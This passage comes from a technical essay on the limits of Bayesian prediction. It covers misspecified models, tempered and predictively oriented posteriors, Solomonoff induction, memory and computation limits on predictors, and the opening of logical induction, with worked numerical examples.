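where d is the theory's KL divergence from the truth per observation, and d* is the smallest such divergence in the class. The reason is that a theory's average log loss settles down to its expected value, which is d plus a term that is the same for every theory. Small differences in d then accumulate over n observations.

In the town where it rains on 90% of days, the divergence is about 0.23 nats a day for the wet theory (60% rain) and 1.15 for the dry one (20%). After a hundred days of typical weather, the odds favor the wet theory by about 10^40 to 1, though its forecast is wrong by 30 percentage points. The posterior measures only how well the two theories do relative to each other, so it doesn't show that both are poor.

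*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends the result to classes that no finite list of parameters can describe. But *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) gives examples in which the result fails even though the prior puts weight around the closest theory.

Misspecification also affects the predictor's reported uncertainty. A 95% *credible interval* is a range that contains 95% of the posterior for some quantity. If the class contains the truth, then with plenty of data the interval usually contains the true value in about 95% of repeated datasets. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that this coverage can differ from 95% when the class excludes the truth, even if the interval has the right centre.

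In their example, somebody estimates an average from n measurements, and every theory in the class puts the standard deviation of the measurements at 1. The credible interval then extends 1.96/√n to either side of its centre. If the real standard deviation is σ, it should extend 1.96σ/√n. For σ = 3, the interval contains the true average in only about 49% of datasets, and for σ = 10 in about 16%. Both widths shrink at the same rate as measurements accumulate, so more data never correct the coverage. (If σ is below 1, the interval is too wide, which is the safer mistake.)

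### The regression experiment

Even when the closest theory is a good one, the posterior may take a very long time to concentrate on it. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) showed this with linear regression, which predicts a number Y from a weighted sum of other numbers, called covariates.

In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment, the program flipped a simulated fair coin to choose how to generate each data point. On tails, it drew the covariates at random and set Y to 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise with variance 1/20. On heads, it set Y and all the covariates to zero. They call the all-zero points "easy" because they lie exactly on the line that the predictor should learn.

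The predictor considered formulas that use the first p covariates, for every p from 0 to 50, with a prior that favoured small p. The only mistake built into this class was that every theory assumed the same noise variance at every point, although the easy points had no noise. The closest theory in the class uses the right four covariates with the right weights, and sets the noise variance to 1/40, the average over both kinds of point.

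On average over 30 runs, the standard posterior did very badly until the sample was large. It favoured formulas with far too many covariates, its predictions had large squared errors, and it underestimated those errors. In a control experiment, where the noise really was constant and Y had the same overall noise variance, it did well in all three respects. Offering 100 covariates instead of 50 made essentially no difference in the control, but greatly delayed recovery in the misspecified case. Grünwald and van Ommen infer, but do not prove, that with unlimited covariates the predictor would never recover.

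An average of bad theories can describe the data better than the best single theory. Complicated formulas that disagree almost everywhere can still agree at zero. Averaging them gives a forecast that is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere, much like the real noise, though no theory in the class has that shape. The posterior therefore gets a low log loss from a mixture of individually poor formulas, but its expected value of Y is the average of those formulas.

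Up to about 100 observations, the predictor's total log loss was lower than that of the best theory in its class, which Grünwald and van Ommen call *hypercompression*. If the class and prior were right, the chance that the predictor would beat a theory drawn from the prior by K nats would be at most e^−K. In the run they show, the predictor's lead by about the 90th observation should have had a probability below e^−30.

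They admit they chose the setup to be "evil", and the effect is weaker if the easy points vary a little. One commonly recommended prior also works with 50% easy points but fails when the share is somewhat higher. Still, they cite a study that found the same kind of overfitting in temperatures at Seattle's airport and in London air pollution data. Several non-Bayesian methods of choosing a formula also had severe problems in their simulations.

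### Updating more slowly

One repair is a *tempered posterior*, which weakens the influence of the data. It raises the probability of the data under each theory to a power η, the *learning rate*, before multiplying it by the prior. Setting η to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged.

Grünwald and van Ommen explain why a smaller η can help by rewriting the tempered update as an ordinary update on a different class. For a small enough η, the closest theory in the old class corresponds to the true distribution in the new one, so realizability holds again and the usual convergence theorems apply. However, learning is slower by a factor of roughly 1/η.

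The right η depends on the unknown truth, so it has to be chosen using the data. Choosing the η that minimizes the log loss of the predictor's averaged forecasts doesn't work, because hypercompression makes that loss misleadingly low. SafeBayes instead scores each η by the expected log loss of a single theory drawn at random from the posterior, so a mixture of bad theories scores badly. In the misspecified experiment, SafeBayes needed about twice as many points as in the control to reach a given error, which is about the best one could expect when half the points carry little information.

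Tempering still leaves the posterior far too confident in the coin example, however. With η = 1/2, each toss moves the log-odds half as far, so a lead of 100 heads gives odds of about 10^15 to 1 instead of 10^30. Safe learning rates help a predictor reach the closest theory, but here both theories are equally far from the truth. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) similarly finds that once the sample is large enough for the posterior to begin concentrating, the choice of η makes no meaningful difference to predictions. Tempering helped greatly in the regression experiment because the posterior had not yet concentrated on the closest theory at the sample sizes where standard updating failed.

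### The guarantee that survives

Whatever the truth is, the predictor keeps the bound on total log loss from the first section, and the proof is short. Let w be the prior weight of some theory, and p(x) the probability that this theory gives to the entire sequence of observations x. Multiplying together all the predictor's successive forecasts for what happened gives m(x), the prior-weighted average of p(x) over all theories. That average is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of them is w × p(x). So

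m(x) ≥ w × p(x)

and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

predictor's total log loss ≤ theory's total log loss + ln(1/w)

This bound holds for every theory in the class and every sequence, including one chosen by an adversary. Demski and Garrabrant explain it by treating the theories as experts and the posterior as trust. Whenever an expert outperforms the predictor, trust in that expert rises, and the predictor will be copying the expert exactly before it can fall more than ln(1/w) behind, where w is the expert's prior weight.

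With two equally weighted theories of the coin, ln(1/w) is 0.69 nats, so the predictor's total loss can exceed either theory's by at most that much. In a record with 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, the heads theory has a total loss of about 7,486 nats. Forecasting the true probability of 1/2 every time would have given a total loss of 6,931 nats. The predictor therefore meets its guarantee even though its loss is about 550 nats higher than that of the true forecast. With a million equally weighted theories, the maximum excess over any one theory's loss is still only 13.8 nats.

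An agent has no guarantee this simple, because its choices affect its data. The inequality compares the predictor with each theory on the same sequence. For an agent, the natural comparison is with the reward it would have earned by acting on one theory from the start, but doing so would have led to different observations, which the agent never saw.

An agent's beliefs may also never settle, even without a tie. For example, a driver who chooses between two roads each morning might have two false theories of the traffic. Theory A fits data from the north road better, but implies that the driver should take the south road. Theory B fits data from the south road better, but implies that the driver should take the north road. The driver may switch back and forth forever. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) explains that the closest theory depends on how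 often the learner takes each action. Berk's theorem describes what the learner will believe if its behaviour stabilises, but doesn't establish whether the behaviour will stabilise.

A predictor whose forecasts people read is partly in the same position. If it forecasts a bank failure and depositors rush to withdraw their money, the inequality still holds for the events that follow. But a rival theory's loss on those events doesn't show how well that theory would have done if people had read its forecasts instead.

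### What a total leaves out

Even an allowance of 13.8 nats on the total loss lets the predictor assign a probability of one in a million to an event to which one of its theories correctly assigned probability 1. The harm bound in the previous section therefore needed a stronger assumption.

A predictor can also forecast its data well and be wrong about quantities that never appear in the data. Suppose a thermometer stands in the sun and always reads three degrees too high. A predictor whose theories all assume an accurate thermometer can forecast every reading perfectly and be wrong about the air temperature every day. Adding a theory with the correct offset wouldn't be enough, because it would make the same forecasts as a theory in which the thermometer is accurate and the air is three degrees warmer. No number of readings would change the odds between the two.

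Log loss contains no term for a predictor's answer to a question whose outcome nobody can observe, such as what would have happened if a city had built a different dam. Other questions concern conditions unlike those in the data, such as the pressure tank's first fill to 15 bar. People would want a powerful predictor to answer both kinds of question because they can't easily check the answers themselves.

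### Checking the model

One reply is that people can find out that a model class is wrong, so they needn't accept it. Gelman and Shalizi think nearly every statistical model in social science is false, and that good Bayesian practice depends on testing models as well as updating them. They recommend *posterior predictive checks*, in which the analyst simulates new datasets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one.

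The coin predictor fails such a check. After 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, it is almost certain of the heads theory, so its simulated datasets contain about 6,667 heads each, with a standard deviation of 47. The real count is 34 standard deviations away. The regression would have failed too, because a lead with a probability below e^−30 is ample evidence that something in the class or prior is wrong.

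Gelman and Shalizi give an example from their work on American voting. Their first model let each state have its own overall leaning but assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the fitted model against survey data showed that this assumption was wrong, so they let the effect vary by state. They then found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They discovered this by comparing the model with the data, without calculating the probability that a model was true.

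This is a good reply to the coin example, and it means extreme posterior odds needn't mislead someone who also checks the fit. But the check happens outside Bayes' rule. Somebody has to decide which features of the data to compare and, after a failure, think of a better theory. Adding a theory called "none of the above" doesn't solve this, because it has to give the data some probability, and Gelman and Shalizi point out that even if one could calculate that probability, including it would generally change the posterior substantially.

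Passing a check is only as informative as the check's chance of failing when the model is wrong. Statisticians disagree about whether posterior predictive checks are sensitive enough, but Gelman and Shalizi note that all sides want a way to reject a model without specifying an alternative. The two also concede that a model that passes every possible check is still open to criticism, because modern models contain many unobserved quantities that the data can't determine.

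The thermometer and the tank are cases of this kind, because simulated readings look just like the real ones, and simulated fills up to 10 bar look just like the real fills. Model checking can catch many errors that show up in the data, but it doesn't help with the hidden quantities and unfamiliar conditions that the loss bound also leaves out.

If a predictor is much smaller than its world, a large enough dataset will almost always reveal some discrepancy between its predictions and the data. Gelman and Shalizi want to use checks to find where the model fails and whether the failure affects the conclusions people care about, rather than give up on the model because of the discrepancy.

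### Recent alternatives to Bayes' rule

Other researchers change the update itself. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews this work and begins with a description of the posterior that doesn't require any theory to be true. The posterior is the distribution of weight over the theories that minimises their weighted average log loss on the data plus the KL divergence of the new weights from the prior. Researchers can change the balance between these two terms with a learning rate, or replace log loss with a different measure of error.

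The usual reason for replacing log loss is that it grows without limit as a forecast probability approaches zero, so one strange observation can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (2026) warns that a single corrupted data point can make the posterior concentrate arbitrarily far from the truth. Many of the alternatives that Jewson reviews limit the influence of such points. They learn somewhat less efficiently if the model class is right, and their scale is arbitrary, so the analyst has to calibrate how strongly the data count. They also have a drawback for safety: a rare accident is a strange observation too, and a method that discounts strange observations may learn too little from it.

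Bayes' rule in Jewson's form averages the losses of the individual theories, which rewards putting all the weight on the best one. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the loss of the averaged forecast. If the class contains the truth, the resulting posterior concentrates on it much as the ordinary one does. If an average of theories predicts better than any single theory, the posterior stays spread over several theories, however much data arrive.

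The new rule fixes the coin forecast. With 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, it gives the heads theory a weight of about 0.515, and the forecast is about 0.505. But that weight is no longer the probability that the heads theory is true, so a user who wants to know which explanation is correct would need some other number. McLatchie and colleagues interpret a theory's weight as reflecting the share of the data for which that theory is the best description.

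The method is also harder to run because it has no simple rule for combining the previous posterior with a new observation, and usually no explicit formula for the weights. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, derive an approximation that works with a much broader range of standard sampling algorithms.

Even an exact version of the predictively oriented forecast can only combine the theories it has. In the town where it rains on 90% of days, the two theories predict rain on 20% and 60% of days. No average of those is above 60%, so the predictively oriented forecast ends up at 60%, as the Bayesian one does.

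## Universal induction and the limits set by a predictor's size

A predictor for the town where it rains on 90% of days needs a larger hypothesis class. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed one that includes every theory a computer program can express. If the world follows any such theory, realizability holds. But no computer can run the resulting predictor, and the predictors people can build are also limited by their size.

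### Every computable theory at once

Suppose the data arrive as a string of bits, with 1 for a rainy day and 0 for a dry one. A *computable theory* is a program that reads the bits so far and returns a probability for the next one. For the town, a program that ignores its input and always returns 0.9 is enough. Solomonoff's mixture gives each program a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. If p(x) is the probability that a program gives to the whole string x, the mixture's probability for x is

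M(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ × p(x) over all programs

(The programs use a code in which none is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.)

As with any mixture, M(x) is at least p(x) times the prior weight of p, for every program p. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calls this property *dominance*. By the regret bound from the last section, the mixture's log loss therefore exceeds that of a program of length ℓ by at most ℓ bits.

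*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) restates Solomonoff's 1978 theorem that if one of the programs is the true theory, the total squared error of the forecasts is also finite. The KL divergence of a forecast, in nats, is at least twice the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. The expected divergences sum to at most ℓ × ln 2, so the expected squared differences sum to at most half of that, or about 0.35ℓ. If the theory of the town takes 200 bits, the limit is about 69. This allows 6,900 forecasts that are each off by 0.1, or 19 years of daily forecasts, but not an endless series of them.

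The lengths depend on the programming language. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), changing the language changes the regret bound only by a constant. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, so in a badly chosen language the 200-bit theory might take a million bits.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the computable theories cover essentially any natural environment we could conceive of. They can cover environments that involve chance because the programs return probabilities. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, replies that this is still an assumption about nature and is hard to evaluate. We have good reason to think that statisticians' methods are computable, but much less to think that nature is. The assumption may not need to hold exactly, since the mixture also converges to the truth for some incomputable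 processes.

The additive bound applies to a system that only predicts. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) finds that when an agent acts on the forecasts, the penalty can be multiplicative, with a factor that depends on the true theory's prior. The paper also proves a matching lower bound for infinitely many computable environments. The penalty can be multiplicative for computable approximations too.

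### A sequence that defeats any given program

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Given any program that returns probabilities for the next bit, we can build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, we run the program on the bits so far and add whichever bit it gives the lower probability, or a 1 if there is a tie.

For example, Laplace's rule forecasts a 1 with probability (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). Its first forecast is 1/2, so the first bit is a 1. The next forecast is 2/3, so the second bit is a 0. The forecast then returns to 1/2, and the sequence continues 101010... forever. Laplace's rule can't learn this pattern because it counts the bits but ignores their order. We could add the alternating pattern to its hypothesis class, but the same recipe would then produce a new sequence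 that defeats the new program.

The predictor's log loss is at least one bit at every step, because it never gives the actual outcome a probability above 1/2. The sequence is computable, since the recipe is a program made up of the predictor and a few lines of code. Used as a theory, that program predicts every bit with certainty and has zero loss. The predictor's regret relative to it therefore grows by at least one bit per observation.

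Oakes published a similar result in statistics in 1985, and Dawid connected it to Putnam's argument, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) recounts. Dawid pointed out that for every statistical forecasting system, there are sequences on which its probabilities are uncalibrated. On the alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., for example, whenever Laplace's rule assigns a probability above 50% to a 1, the next bit is a 0.

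A probabilistic predictor still fails to find the pattern, but it can avoid staying confidently wrong. Suppose its class includes the theory that every bit is a fair coin toss, with a prior of 1/8. By the regret bound, its total loss on n bits is at most n + 3, and the recipe makes the loss at least n. Its loss can therefore exceed n by at most 3 bits over the entire sequence. About nine 60–40 forecasts would use up those 3 bits, so the rest must be close to 1/2.

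Such a sequence is also unlikely to occur naturally, but an adversary with a copy of the predictor and a slightly larger computer could generate one.

### Outside its own class

Solomonoff's mixture stays within ℓ bits of every program, including the ones that generate these sequences, so it isn't computable and lies outside the class of theories it averages. If a machine in the world computed the mixture's forecasts and they appeared in the data, no computable theory would describe that world. Including every computable theory therefore guarantees realizability only if the predictor isn't part of the world.

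Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's idea rigorous around 1970, used a larger class. It includes programs that may run forever without producing another bit, so the probabilities of the next bit being 0 or 1 can add up to less than one. A mixture over this class does belong to it. Running more programs for longer never lowers the total, so we can approximate M(x) from below.

But a forecast is a ratio, M(x followed by 1) / M(x), and the estimates of the numerator and denominator are both still rising. The ratio can therefore go up or down, and nothing indicates when it has settled. Sterkenburg shows that the forecasts are only *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce approximations that eventually converge, but a later approximation may be worse than an earlier one. Anyone who needs a forecast by a deadline has to stop the approximation at some point. If a program decides when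 to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

Two common defences of Solomonoff's mixture are that the choice of programming language stops mattering with enough data, and that real systems can use computable approximations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* points out that these defences are in tension, because every computable approximation fails to converge on some computable sequence.

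### How long a universal predictor has to be

A more modest goal is to predict every *simple* sequence. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved in 2006 that a predictor able to learn all sequences of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least

n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or the predictor. Here a predictor guesses the next bit outright, and "learning" a sequence means that its guesses are all correct from some point on.

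The proof reuses the diagonal sequence. If the shortest program for a predictor has K bits, adding c bits of code to flip each guess gives a program that generates a sequence on which every guess is wrong. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n can't fail this way on any of them, so the complexity of the diagonal sequence must exceed n. That complexity is at most K + c, so K + c > n. The same proof works for a predictor that returns probabilities, if learning means that its probability for the correct bit converges to 1.

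Legg also shows that a predictor barely longer than this is enough. Its length is less than

n + 1 + 2 log2(n + 1) + c

with a different constant c. For n = 1,000, this is about 1,021 bits plus the constant. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and copies one that agrees with the data so far. Nearly all of its length goes on a single number, the count of those programs that produce output forever. Without that number, it couldn't tell when to stop waiting for programs that will never produce another bit.

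The theorem is about learning *all* the sequences up to some complexity. A program that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence that begins with a million random bits and continues with zeros, although the sequence is far more complex than the program.

A thousand bits is only about 125 characters of text, so program length by itself is not much of a restriction. Given unlimited time and memory, one short program can learn every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute, so the sequences that require long predictors are extremely slow to generate. The argument also works with computing time or memory in place of length, and this matters more for a real predictor. A predictor with a fixed time for each forecast fails on some sequence that takes only slightly longer to generate, and a world much larger than the predictor has room for machines that could generate it.

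Legg also shows that above some value of n, nobody can prove that any particular program learns all sequences up to complexity n, even though such programs exist. He puts this value at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system.

### Questions about the predictor's own answers

All of these limits come from computation. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) derives others that would hold even for a predictor with unlimited computing power in a finite universe without chaos.

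Wolpert describes an *inference device* by two functions of the universe's whole history, one giving the question the device faces and the other its yes-or-no answer. The device *infers* a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, there is a question that the device answers "yes" exactly when the quantity has that value. No device can infer its own answer, because for the value "no" there would have to be a question that it answers "yes" exactly when it answers "no".

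Two devices also cannot always both be right about each other. Suppose somebody asks device A whether B will answer "yes", and at the same time asks B whether A will answer "no". A is right only if the two answers match, and B is right only if they differ, so at least one must be wrong, however powerful they both are.

These arguments apply to devices that must answer yes or no and be right every time. A probabilistic predictor doesn't have to meet that standard, but it still faces a limit. Suppose we ask it for the probability that the number it is about to print will be below 1/2. If it prints 0.4, the statement is true, and if it prints 0.6, the statement is false, so in both cases it gave the truth a probability of only 0.4. The best it can do is print 1/2 and lose one bit, while somebody who reads the printout loses nothing. (A construction called a reflective oracle avoids the contradiction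 by allowing random answers at the threshold.) Wolpert also has a probabilistic result, which limits the product of two devices' error probabilities and formally resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

The contradictions come from questions that depend on the devices' own answers. They don't stop a predictor from forecasting rain accurately in a town where its forecasts don't affect the weather.

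### A hundred bits of memory

A predictor is also limited by its memory. Suppose the world draws a random string of 1,000 bits and then repeats it forever. The first cycle determines every later bit. A short program can learn any such sequence by looking back one cycle, as Legg notes, but it needs enough memory to hold the cycle. If it knows the cycle's length, its loss is 1,000 bits in the first cycle and zero after that.

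Now suppose the predictor has only 100 bits of memory, plus a free clock that gives its position in the cycle. Let S be the string and U the contents of memory at the start of some later cycle. The predictor's forecasts during the cycle can depend only on U and on the bits it has seen since the cycle began. Multiplying these forecasts together gives a probability for each possible 1,000-bit string, so U determines a single distribution over strings. The expected log loss from forecasting S with such a distribution is at least the entropy of S given U:

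expected loss per cycle ≥ H(S | U) = H(S) − I(S; U) ≥ 1,000 − 100 = 900 bits

H(S) is 1,000 bits because all the strings are equally likely. I(S; U), the information the memory carries about the string, is at most 100 bits because the memory is only 100 bits long.

The predictor can achieve this bound by storing the first 100 bits of the string and forecasting 1/2 for the other 900. Without the free clock, it would need about 10 bits to keep track of its position, and the loss would be about 910.

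In a hundred cycles, the small predictor loses at least 90,000 bits, while the one with enough memory loses 1,000. Realizability doesn't prevent this loss, which can occur even when the class includes the true theory and the exact posterior P_n identifies it after one cycle. All of the remaining error comes from the difference between P_n and the approximation Q, so more memory will reduce it but more data won't.

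The error is also fairly harmless. A predictor this small treats a deterministic world as mostly random, so it forecasts 1/2 for 900 bits, and about half of them turn out to be 1s.

### Are coarse regularities enough?

A random string is the worst case because it has no pattern that would let the predictor store it more compactly. The real world has many patterns, and people seldom need every detail, so a weather forecaster, for example, doesn't track individual molecules.

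Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this reply on elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. For some of the 256 possible rules, the fastest way to find the state after a million steps is thought to be to run all million. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single symbol, and looked for a rule that the blocks would follow.

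Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for rules that describe blocks of cells instead of single cells, and found one for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automata. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if we count a block of three cells as a 1 only when all three are 1s, the blocks follow rule 128, which soon settles into a steady state.

The reply is weaker than the figure of 240 suggests, because some of the coarse rules are as complicated as the originals and others are trivial. Rule 110, for example, can carry out any computation, but it has a very simple coarse version that only tracks whether a certain five-cell pattern appears. That pattern never appears after the start, so the forecast is always 0, which is correct but tells you almost nothing. They found no coarse version of the other 16 rules, which include rule 30.

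In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps, using 100 million tokens of data for each rule. The models soon mastered rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 with more computation. All three rules are deterministic and equally short to write down. The simple coarse version of rule 54 that Israeli and Goldenfeld report is another trivial one, so trained networks may find regularities that grouping cells into blocks misses.

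A small predictor also needs a prior that favours regularities. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a hypothetical learner with 1 GB of memory whose prior treats every arrangement of the rest of the universe as equally likely. By the second law of thermodynamics, the learner could never reduce its uncertainty about the rest of the universe by more than 1 GB, whatever it measured. To learn about large-scale structure from a small amount of data, it would need a prior that makes some arrangements more likely than others, as Solomonoff's does by favouring short programs.

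I think the reply succeeds for most everyday forecasts, but some safety questions depend on details. For example, "tanks like this rarely burst" is a good coarse regularity, but whether a particular tank will burst may depend on a hairline crack.

### Worlds bigger than the predictor

The *big world hypothesis* in reinforcement learning, which Javed and Sutton stated in 2024, is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Faster computers may not change this. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that more computation also means more complex agents in the world, which a full simulation would have to include.

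In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) define an agent's capacity as the information its memory carries about the past, and its error as the average KL divergence from the forecast it could make with the whole history to the one it makes from memory. In the repeating world, the predictor with 100 bits of memory has an error of 0.9 bits per observation, which would fall to zero at 1,000 bits. Kumar and colleagues want test environments where the error never reaches zero and each doubling of capacity cuts it by a similar factor.

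In one experiment with the cellular automaton rule 110, neural networks saw 16 cells of a 32-cell row and predicted those cells up to 16 steps ahead. For the longer predictions, doubling a network's capacity roughly halved its error. However, the 32-bit world is far smaller than any of these networks, and the experiment imitates a big world by hiding half of the cells.

They also want a world where the best small agent must keep learning forever. The repeating world fails this test because every bit of the string is equally useful, so the predictor can stop learning once its memory is full. In a world where different facts become useful at different times, the predictor would have to keep discarding old information to make room for new.

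Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, put the agent inside the environment, as a finite region of something like Conway's Game of Life. However large the region, there are behaviours it can't produce. They propose a measure, *interactivity*, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. They prove that an agent seeking to maximise it is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. In their experiment, agents observed only their own outputs. Deep linear networks sustained their interactivity and gained more from extra layers, while the interactivity of networks with the standard ReLU nonlinearity collapsed. These results are weak evidence about forecasting an outside world, because the measure is zero by definition for an agent whose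 predictor stops changing.

For a predictor, the most informative of these papers is Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, which works out what a limited memory should keep. The predictor tracks hidden quantities that drift at random, using noisy measurements, and it knows the true model of how they drift. For a single quantity, the lowest achievable average squared error is

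E_full + e^(−2B) × (E_none − E_full)

where E_full is the error with unlimited memory, E_none is the error with no memory, and B is the capacity in nats. Each additional *bit* of capacity removes three quarters of the avoidable error that is left.

When a predictor must forecast many quantities, the best policy allocates memory first to those with the most avoidable error, and others may get none. One of their examples has 300 quantities, in three groups of 100 whose random drift has a variance of 10, 3 and 1 per step. Their formula implies that the group with variance 1 gets no memory until the total capacity exceeds about 250 bits. Below that, the predictor ignores measurements of those quantities and always forecasts their long-run average.

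One of the calm quantities might be a slow leak in a reactor. Wen and colleagues note that their solution also covers a weighted error, so a designer can make the predictor remember the leak by giving it enough weight. But the designer has to choose the weights in advance, because the predictor can't recover measurements it has already discarded.

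## Logical induction: probabilities for statements not yet proved

A predictor that remembers everything can still fall short of the exact posterior because it hasn't had time to compute it. The natural response to this logical uncertainty is to assign a probability to each possible result of a computation, but standard probability theory doesn't allow this. *Logical induction*, the best-developed theory that does, has strong long-run guarantees but none for any single question.

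### Every theorem has probability 1

If A implies B, the rules of probability make B at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Its probability must therefore be at least that of "1 + 1 = 2", which is 1. If the claim is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives the claim probability 0. Someone who hasn't computed the digit would sensibly answer 10%, but that answer breaks the rules.

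The usual argument for the rules of probability is that anyone whose probabilities break them will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money however the world turns out. To avoid every Dutch book, you would have to know every logical fact that a bookmaker might know. Suppose you sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if a particular digit of pi is 7, and it is 7. That sale alone is a Dutch book, because pi has the same digits in every possible world.

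Philosophers have long tried to weaken this requirement of logical omniscience. In 1967 Ian Hacking, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, pointed out that someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He suggested that people need to be certain only of the logical truths they know. Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), treated "this theory implies that observation" as a separate statement with its own probability. This helps with cases like Mercury's orbit. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in the orbit long before Einstein showed that general relativity explains it, and the explanation counted strongly in the theory's favour. A logically omniscient Bayesian would have learned nothing from Einstein's calculation, having known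 from the start what the theory implied. In 2004 Haim Gaifman proposed requiring consistency only within a limited set of statements that the reasoner is considering.

Such proposals relax the rules until somebody finds a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that these proposals don't specify which probabilities are reasonable in the meantime.

No program can compute a single perfect set of probabilities for arithmetic either. Such probabilities would be 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every refutable one, so a program that computed them would separate the two kinds, which logicians have shown is impossible. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) looks for a less demanding computable function that still respects the logical relations between statements in a natural way, but doesn't find one. Logical induction instead uses a sequence of computable probability assignments that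 become consistent only in the limit.

### Learning from a theory that is too slow to run

A predictor that can't run its theories in time, like the one with the year-long weather simulations, could still update on guesses about what they predict. Suppose it has two theories of a string of bits, each with probability 1/2. Theory B treats every bit as a fair coin toss. Theory A fixes each bit by a computation that takes far too long to run. From partial clues, the predictor guesses that there is a 70% chance that A's computation gives a 1 for the next bit. The next bit is a 1. If the predictor uses its guess in Bayes' rule in place of the number it couldn't compute, A's posterior is

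(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.58

Exact computation would have given a posterior of 0.67 if A's computation gives a 1, or 0 if it gives a 0. So 0.58 is certain to be wrong as an estimate of the exact posterior, though it is a reasonable average of the two possibilities. Seeing a 1 also raises the probability that A's computation gives a 1 from 0.7 to 0.875. Weighting 0.67 by 0.875 and 0 by 0.125 gives 0.58 again.

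Guessing A's bits makes learning slower than computing them exactly. Suppose A is true, and the predictor's 70% guesses about its bits are right 70% of the time. Each observation moves the log-odds towards A by about 0.08 nats on average, compared with 0.69 for exact computation, so the predictor needs about eight times as much data. If it has no clues and always guesses 50%, the two theories make identical forecasts and A's posterior stays at 1/2 however much data it sees.

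Overconfident guesses do more harm. If the predictor gives a 1% chance to a bit that A's computation produces, A's odds fall by a factor of 50 even though A's prediction was correct. A predictor with theories it can't run therefore needs good probabilities for the results of computations.

### Deductions, prices and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70%. The reasoner publishes new prices every day.

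Meanwhile, a *deductive process* produces a growing list of proved statements. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to an official database. The aim is to price statements well long before their proofs arrive.

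The *traders* are programs whose daily computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number. Each day, a trader outputs a strategy that specifies how many shares of each statement to buy or sell, depending on prices up to and including that day's.

A very simple trader can compare the price of a statement with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. It profits from any gap between them without any information about what the statement means. (Researchers look for similar gaps when they test language models for coherence.) A trader can contribute one small piece of logical knowledge and ignore everything else, unlike a theory in the Bayesian mixtures of the earlier sections, which has to forecast all the data by itself.

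### The no-exploitation criterion

To define profit, we need to value shares in unsettled statements. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings separately in every *plausible world*, meaning any way of labelling statements true or false that agrees with the statements proved so far and with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world may contradict arithmetic, as long as the deductive process hasn't yet revealed the contradiction.

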